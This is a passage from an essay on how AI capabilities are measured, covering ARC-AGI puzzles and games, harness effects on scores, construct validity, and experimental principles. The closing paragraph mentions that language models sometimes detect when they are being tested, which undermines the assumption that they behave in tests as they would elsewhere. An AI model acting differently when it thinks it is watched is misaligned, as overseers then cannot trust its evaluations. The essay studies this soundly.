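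When people drew the correct grid, they also stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the other cases, the model's rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them in a way the designer had not intended.

The unintended rules often depended on details of the input. Models receive each grid as an array of numbers arbitrarily assigned to colours, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. On one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini produced a rule about the size of the numbers, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. No one who saw only the colours could have used this rule, so the text version gave models a possible shortcut that people did not have. On the same puzzle, o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

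Mitchell reports that the rules the models stated almost always matched the grids they drew, even when the grids were wrong. This is good evidence that the models described the rules they had used, though a rule can match a grid without having produced it. Three examples seldom rule out all the alternative rules, so it is unfair to call every unintended rule a mistake. A fairer test would add grids on which the rival rules give different answers. *PotARCin* (2026) applies a similar approach to ARC-AGI-1, testing whether a solver can reuse an inferred rule in closely related cases.

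Accuracy could also understate how much the models had understood. When Mitchell's group gave them pictures instead of numbers, the models solved few puzzles, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

In a parallel dispute over letter strings, Martha Lewis and Mitchell had used altered alphabets to cast doubt on a 2023 report by Taylor Webb and colleagues that GPT-3 could match people at analogies. GPT models were also less robust than people on most altered versions of Webb's other problems, which used short stories and grids of digits. Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered alphabets also test whether a model can count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly. GPT-4 could solve the altered-alphabet problems when they let it write and run code.

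Code can store the strange alphabet and look up the next letter, but GPT-4 had to recognise that the problem was about the next letter. The reply therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 could find the analogy. But people solved the altered problems without a computer, so Lewis and Mitchell were still right that people were more robust. Webb's result was for a language model combined with a tool, and the same complication soon affected ARC.

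### Games without instructions

ARC Prize previewed its third version in July 2025, well before any system had mastered the second, and released it in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

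According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first two versions tested whether a system could infer a rule from examples already chosen for it. The third version's games also test exploring and setting goals. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize argued in a talk, summarised by AI Engineer, that existing video games were unsuitable. Models' training data includes text about Pokémon, so success at it may reflect what they remember rather than what they learn while playing.

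The preview ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. In the full version, the number of actions is part of the score. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took. Time spent thinking costs nothing. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, with a total weight of 15, and a system completes the first three. If it takes as many actions as the baseline, it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many, each level score falls to a quarter and the game score to 10%.

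ARC-AGI-3's scoring rules have changed since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, at launch, the maximum score per level was 1.0 and the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The limit of 1.15 comes from *Schema* (2026), and ARC Prize now describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch, but the April revision of ARC Prize's paper lists 0.50%. An easier baseline could explain the whole difference, because raising the baseline *h* by 41% doubles a squared score.

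ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by someone, not that every person solved them all. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

### Two ways to run the same model

At launch the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it can remember between requests.

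OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest parts. One screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see no more than its last 42 screens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when researchers kept its private reasoning and had it summarise long records instead of losing the oldest parts. Sol also wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

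OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize found a large effect too when it tested Astra on hidden games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves private reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

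| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to put its ideas in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. A model that reasons a little may work something out privately and then lose it.

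The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Taking this memory away from a model adds an auxiliary task demand, since the model must write down everything it will need later. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI, a machine with human-level general intelligence, should be able to cope with the minimal interface, and that only a common interface allows fair comparisons between companies. The second argument is stronger. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparable figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.

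Some harnesses supply strategies for a particular game as well as memory. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness hand-made for one game, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the credit belonged to the people who wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no game-specific strategies, and Astra earned its high scores on games that ARC Prize had not published, so such strategies cannot explain its result.

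### What Astra's score measures

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize reports that it had wrongly expected machines to need more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. However, the people may not have been trying to save actions. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to play quickly. Astra had no limit on thinking time before each move, and cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for a person before bonuses.

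The early failures may not have been mainly failures to discover rules either. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games with short strings of text in place of the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 1% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. Some of the original difficulty probably lay in reading the grids, or in the harness. But the rewritten games lost some of the spatial logic, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few actions.

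Practice is harder to rule out. In his 2019 guidelines, Chollet asked for a test that nobody could practise for. Keeping the games secret prevents developers from training on those exact games, but they can still make thousands of similar ones because the format has been public since July 2025. If OpenAI did this, Astra's success would still be an achievement, but the experience term in Chollet's formula would be much larger than it appears from the number of actions.

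While it played, Astra kept notes in its own compact code on where objects were and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. The notes support his view that such models are useful. They give less support to his older claim that developers would have to build such models in, unless OpenAI built them into Astra. Marcus complained that little is known about how Astra works, and he considers the key open question to be how robust its ability is.

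### A sharper theory or a moving target

There are good reasons to think the change from grids to games came from Chollet's theory. He proposed interactive tests in 2019, when no machine was close to solving ARC, and counting actions measures experience more directly than marking a grid right or wrong. ARC Prize also began work on the games before models had mastered ARC-AGI-2, so it was not simply reacting to models passing that test.

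The choice of tasks follows less clearly from the theory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between humans and AI "definitionally a moving target". If designers keep the tasks that people can do and current models cannot, a low score at launch results from that selection and is weak evidence of how intelligent the models are overall. Someone could as easily collect tasks that are easy for models and hard for people, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers without paper, and people would score close to zero. Looking for failures is a sensible way to find out what models still lack, but the launch scores should not be used to estimate how far models are from human intelligence.

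The later scores are more informative because they could contradict claims ARC Prize had already made. Its specific prediction about action efficiency failed. Its claim that scaling alone would not close the gaps in ARC-AGI-2 is hard to judge because developers changed both their training methods and the size of their models. By Lakatos's standard, this is a better record than that of a critic who only collects new errors. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet had also said in the spring that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would mean real progress towards AGI. When the rise came, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress and repeated its statement from launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

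In 2019, Chollet claimed that a machine with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and expected progress on ARC to confirm or refute it. One early comparison does not support the claim: TNW reports that Astra made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 but scored no higher than its predecessor on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Chollet could fairly object that such indexes reward knowledge and existing skills. A better test would be to give several models the same few demonstrations of unfamiliar office or laboratory tasks and see whether their ARC scores predict how quickly they learn.

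ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement in AI systems. Case and Danger already refer to a test of open-ended innovation as ARC-AGI-4. Such a test would be harder to score than a grid or a game, because nobody can specify the right invention in advance. It may need human judges, and Chollet dismissed the Turing test in 2019 partly because it relies on unreliable judges.

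## 2025–2026: what a benchmark must prove before it counts as a measurement

If judges scored machines' inventions, ARC Prize would still have to show that the scores measured inventiveness rather than the judges' taste. Psychologists have long had this problem. An employer who tests applicants for a typing job can compare the scores with how well people later type. Nobody can check an anxiety test that way, because no other measure of anxiety is good enough to serve as the standard. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to validate a test without such a standard.

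### Sweating palms and thermometers

Suppose a psychologist thinks test X measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. But ambitious students might sweat too, so X could be measuring ambition. So she compares X with other measures. It correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.55 with how much electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

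Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws behind such predictions a nomological network. The laws connect constructs (attributes nobody can observe directly) to each other and to observable things. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so the meaning of "anxiety" becomes more precise as psychologists discover more laws about it.

Duhem argued that a failed prediction may be the fault of the test, the comparison measure or the theory, so researchers have to correct tests and theories together. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. But thermometers gave more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, so scientists came to trust them over touch. The theory of moving molecules later explained why thermometers worked. Defenders of a bad test could also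 claim that it had outgrown its original standard, but Cronbach and Meehl held that they cannot maintain this claim if the test's predictions keep failing.

They also discussed coaching, which resembles training a model for a benchmark. A test can still be a valid measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor test if coaching improves only the scores. By this standard, a benchmark can remain valid after a developer trains a model on thousands of ARC-like games, provided the model also gets better at unfamiliar problems of other kinds.

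Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity:

| Kind of validity | What researchers check | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the whole capacity | An exam written for pupils without calculators uses convenient numbers, so it does not cover harder arithmetic |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other tests of the same capacity | A model that passes one set of false-belief stories should pass another |
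| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from those on tests of other capacities | Scores for commonsense reasoning should not simply follow scores for factual knowledge |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with an accepted outside standard | A programming score should predict how often the model's repairs work in real software |

Ullman's altered stories were in effect a check of convergent validity, and GPT-3.5 did badly on them.

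### 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how far designers of language-model benchmarks follow such standards. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A small OpenAI model screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the evidence for its validity.

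About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity.

The contested definitions are the most serious defect by Cronbach and Meehl's standard. If two researchers mean different things by "reasoning", the same evidence may convince one that a test measures it and the other that it does not.

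The percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, with an average agreement of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It mostly measured what researchers reported, so some benchmarks may be valid even if their designers never argued that they were.

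Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for unrelated demands, such as a difficult answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. When reusing a dataset, report its limitations and compare results with the original.
5. Check for contamination and keep some items secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
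7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Its designers wrote that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues suggest measuring how much each contributes. They would also let a model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program would calculate, so that a slip in arithmetic would not look like a failure of reasoning. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics but that its connection to logical reasoning in general needs more explanation.

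The checklist requires a definition but doesn't tell designers where to find a good one. Researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap.

### A theory of human abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain these correlations. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory organises the results of more than a century of such work by grouping narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a series of examples, under broad ones, such as reasoning.

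Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used this theory to define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Gary Marcus is one of the authors. They adapted tests of human abilities for machines and gave each of ten broad abilities 10% of the total score:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
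|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives this approach credit for fixing the ten areas in advance. A system cannot pass by excelling in only a few, and designers cannot drop an area after seeing the results without openly revising the definition. The separate scores are also useful because they show that GPT-5 improved greatly at mathematics but not at storing new memories.

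The total is harder to defend. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the theory is older than the argument about AI, but the choices of how to adapt the tests and weight the results are new. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning each counted double, but 50% if the three kinds of memory did. Averaging the ten scores also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give both models 0% because neither could store long-term memories.

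A deeper problem is that the evidence for the theory comes from differences between people. People who can do calculus can almost always remember new things too, unless they have brain damage. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a dog, which would score zero on a written intelligence test that is valid for humans, partly because it cannot read. A machine may instead have an advantage, because it may have learned the format of a human test from its training data.

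### Whether there is a single scale

Some researchers doubt that intelligence has a total to measure. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast two views. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees. One realist definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, has the form

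intelligence of a system = Σ (weight of each environment × the system's success in it).

Pluralists deny that any such set of weights makes sense across very different systems. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has walked. This works well in an empty landscape but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, in different ways. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer would call it the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that produces a precise intelligence score, somebody could write an equally plausible one that gives a very different result.

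Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own difficulty. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything.

Combined scores can be useful even though the case against a single natural scale is strong. Economists combine the prices of bread and rent into one index by weighting them by household spending. The weights make sense because the index has a purpose. Researchers could similarly weight a machine's abilities by how much a particular job requires them, although the result would measure suitability for that job, not general intelligence. Pluralism is also no reason to stop measuring particular capacities, such as tracking beliefs.

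### Inferring capacities from scores

Researchers can look for patterns in models' own scores instead of borrowing a list of abilities from psychology. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that two earlier ways of doing this both went wrong. In one, researchers applied factor analysis to language models as if they were people. But larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the main "ability" these researchers found was mostly a stand-in for size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

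If scores on two benchmarks each correlate 0.9 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate 0.81 with each other. A researcher who ignores size could easily conclude that both benchmarks measure the same ability.

Others predicted scores with scaling laws, which are formulas relating performance to size. Their method did not separate real differences in ability from measurement error, and Kearns found that the resulting capacities were hard to interpret and fitted the original benchmarks too closely. His structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

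1. A model's size helps to predict its capacities.
2. Those capacities, plus measurement error, determine its benchmark scores.

Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores. It explained the scores more simply than ordinary factor analysis and did not produce the factor that had stood in for model size. It also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method. Those predictions test the model's account of the capacities, because a false account would be less likely to predict new results.

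Kearns also hopes that combining many imperfect benchmarks will make their errors cancel out. This works only for independent errors. Suppose ten benchmarks each have a random error of 5 points, and contamination raises every score by another 5 points. Averaging the ten reduces the random error to about 1.6 points but leaves the 5 points from contamination. If models use the same shortcut on several benchmarks, researchers using a statistical method can mistake the shortcut for a capacity. And because the method requires each model's size, outsiders cannot apply it fully to commercial models whose developers keep the size secret.

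### A network for language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to state the theory before they write the test. For reasoning, they would first specify how it should relate to narrower tasks, such as logical deduction and planning, and to other capacities, such as working memory. They would then write items such as "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?" and check whether the scores fit those predictions. For language models, the theory also needs predictions about shortcuts. This sequence is the famous Fibonacci series, so a model may remember that 21 comes next. If the test measures reasoning, models should do about as well on unfamiliar sequences that are no more complicated.

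Freiesleben prefers this approach to Denny Borsboom's. Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the capacity exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too hard to show for language models, because researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. He is probably right about reasoning in general. But the Othello experiments came close to Borsboom's standard for one narrow capacity, since changing the model's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted.

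Language models are also easier to study this way than people, because researchers can give the same model hundreds of tests without tiring it. Even in psychology, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Freiesleben recommends starting from the human theory, partly because readers take "reasoning" to mean what it means for people. He accepts that the network for language models may differ. If reasoning scores correlate with working-memory scores in people but not in models, either the tests do not measure reasoning in models, or reasoning in models depends less on working memory. We cannot tell from the missing correlation which is true. An experiment that increased the memory load of a reasoning task and left the rest unchanged would be more informative.

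### Claiming less

A more modest proposal is to limit what people conclude from scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the basic argument as

*M*(*F*) and *A* imply *I*,

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *I* is the conclusion a researcher wants to draw, and *A* is everything else she has to assume. They ask researchers to state the conclusion, list the assumptions, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

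The smallest useful conclusion from a benchmark score is that the model will do about as well on new items of the same kind. This is safe if the benchmark has enough items, they are independent of the model's training, and they are drawn at random from the same source as the new ones. Larger conclusions need more assumptions. The ImageNet benchmark, for example, has programs sort pictures into categories. To conclude from rising ImageNet scores that programs are getting better at recognising images in general, a researcher must also assume that the improvement carries over to other collections of pictures and that ImageNet's categories are a fair sample of what people mean by image recognition.

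Failures need similarly careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a sociological competition, every program was poor at predicting how young people's lives would turn out. The programs may have had too few examples or lacked important information, so their failure does not show that lives are unpredictable.

Researchers can use this approach on existing benchmarks without first agreeing on a theory of reasoning. But Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks included any randomly chosen items, so many may not support even the smallest conclusion. The approach also does little to help researchers decide what reasoning is. Freiesleben makes the same criticism of the broader tradition it comes from, and regards nomological networks as a complement to that tradition.

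### Experiments on unfamiliar minds

Melanie Mitchell would put more effort into experiments than into harder benchmarks. Her six principles, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, are in brief:

1. Be aware of your tendency to see human traits in machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations.
3. Vary the items to test whether a capacity is robust.
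4. Investigate how the system produces its answers.
5. Distinguish competence from performance.
6. Analyse failures and take negative results seriously.

The fourth principle can sometimes be applied without access to a system's internal activity. Many children can recite numbers before they understand them as quantities, and psychologists have learned about the difference from behaviour alone. For the sixth, Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was a less common piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. That pattern is evidence about how the model works, and a single accuracy score would not have shown it.

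Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz make a similar case from animal research in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*. In one test of whether dogs keep track of hidden objects, an experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the reward somewhere else, and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed, and researchers concluded that they could not track hidden objects. Later work showed that the dogs were following the container instead of the reward, and several other tests now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

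Language models' errors in arithmetic can have a similar cause. A model receives a long number as tokens that may each contain several digits. If the tokenizer divides numbers from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 765432 becomes 765 and 432, so the groups do not line up for addition. Dividing from the right turns the first number into 1, 234 and 567, which lines up with 765 and 432. Voudouris and colleagues report that this change can greatly improve a model's arithmetic. The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence that the model could not add.

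They give image recognition as an example of the opposite mistake. Programs that matched or beat people at naming objects could fail completely when researchers changed a picture in ways no person would notice. The programs had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

Experiments like these can distinguish between explanations that a table of scores cannot, but they seldom produce a number for comparing many systems. They work best alongside a nomological network. The conclusion about dogs is credible because several different tests support it (convergent validity), and each well-controlled experiment adds or removes a link in the network.

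### Results about models that nobody uses any more

Careful work takes time, and developers replace models quickly. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-3.5 while Pi and colleagues were testing it. According to Mitchell, people tell her and other critics that their negative results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. She replies that it is hard to do science when people use speculation about the future to reject studies of current systems.

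Her reply is right about the speculation, but the objection has some merit. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to over 60% in about six months, so a study that took a year to show that models could not play such games would have described models that few people still used.

Findings about a test last longer than findings about a model. HANS showed that a system can do well on MNLI by matching words, and this remains true whatever later models do. Researchers can also run an existing control on a new model within days if they have kept some items private or can generate new ones. They could reduce the delay further by preparing controls before a model's release and publishing the results for each version. Someone who has to decide this month whether to use a new model cannot wait for several laboratories to replicate a result, so her best course is to draw only the narrow conclusions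 the available tests support.

Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which breaks the auxiliary assumption that a system behaves in a test as it would outside one. Cronbach and Meehl described a check for a related problem in people. Psychologists gave the same questionnaire with instructions either to tell the truth or to make a good impression on an employer, and the change in scores showed how far the answers depended on the occasion. Researchers could similarly give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test, but they would first need to find out which signs the model detects.
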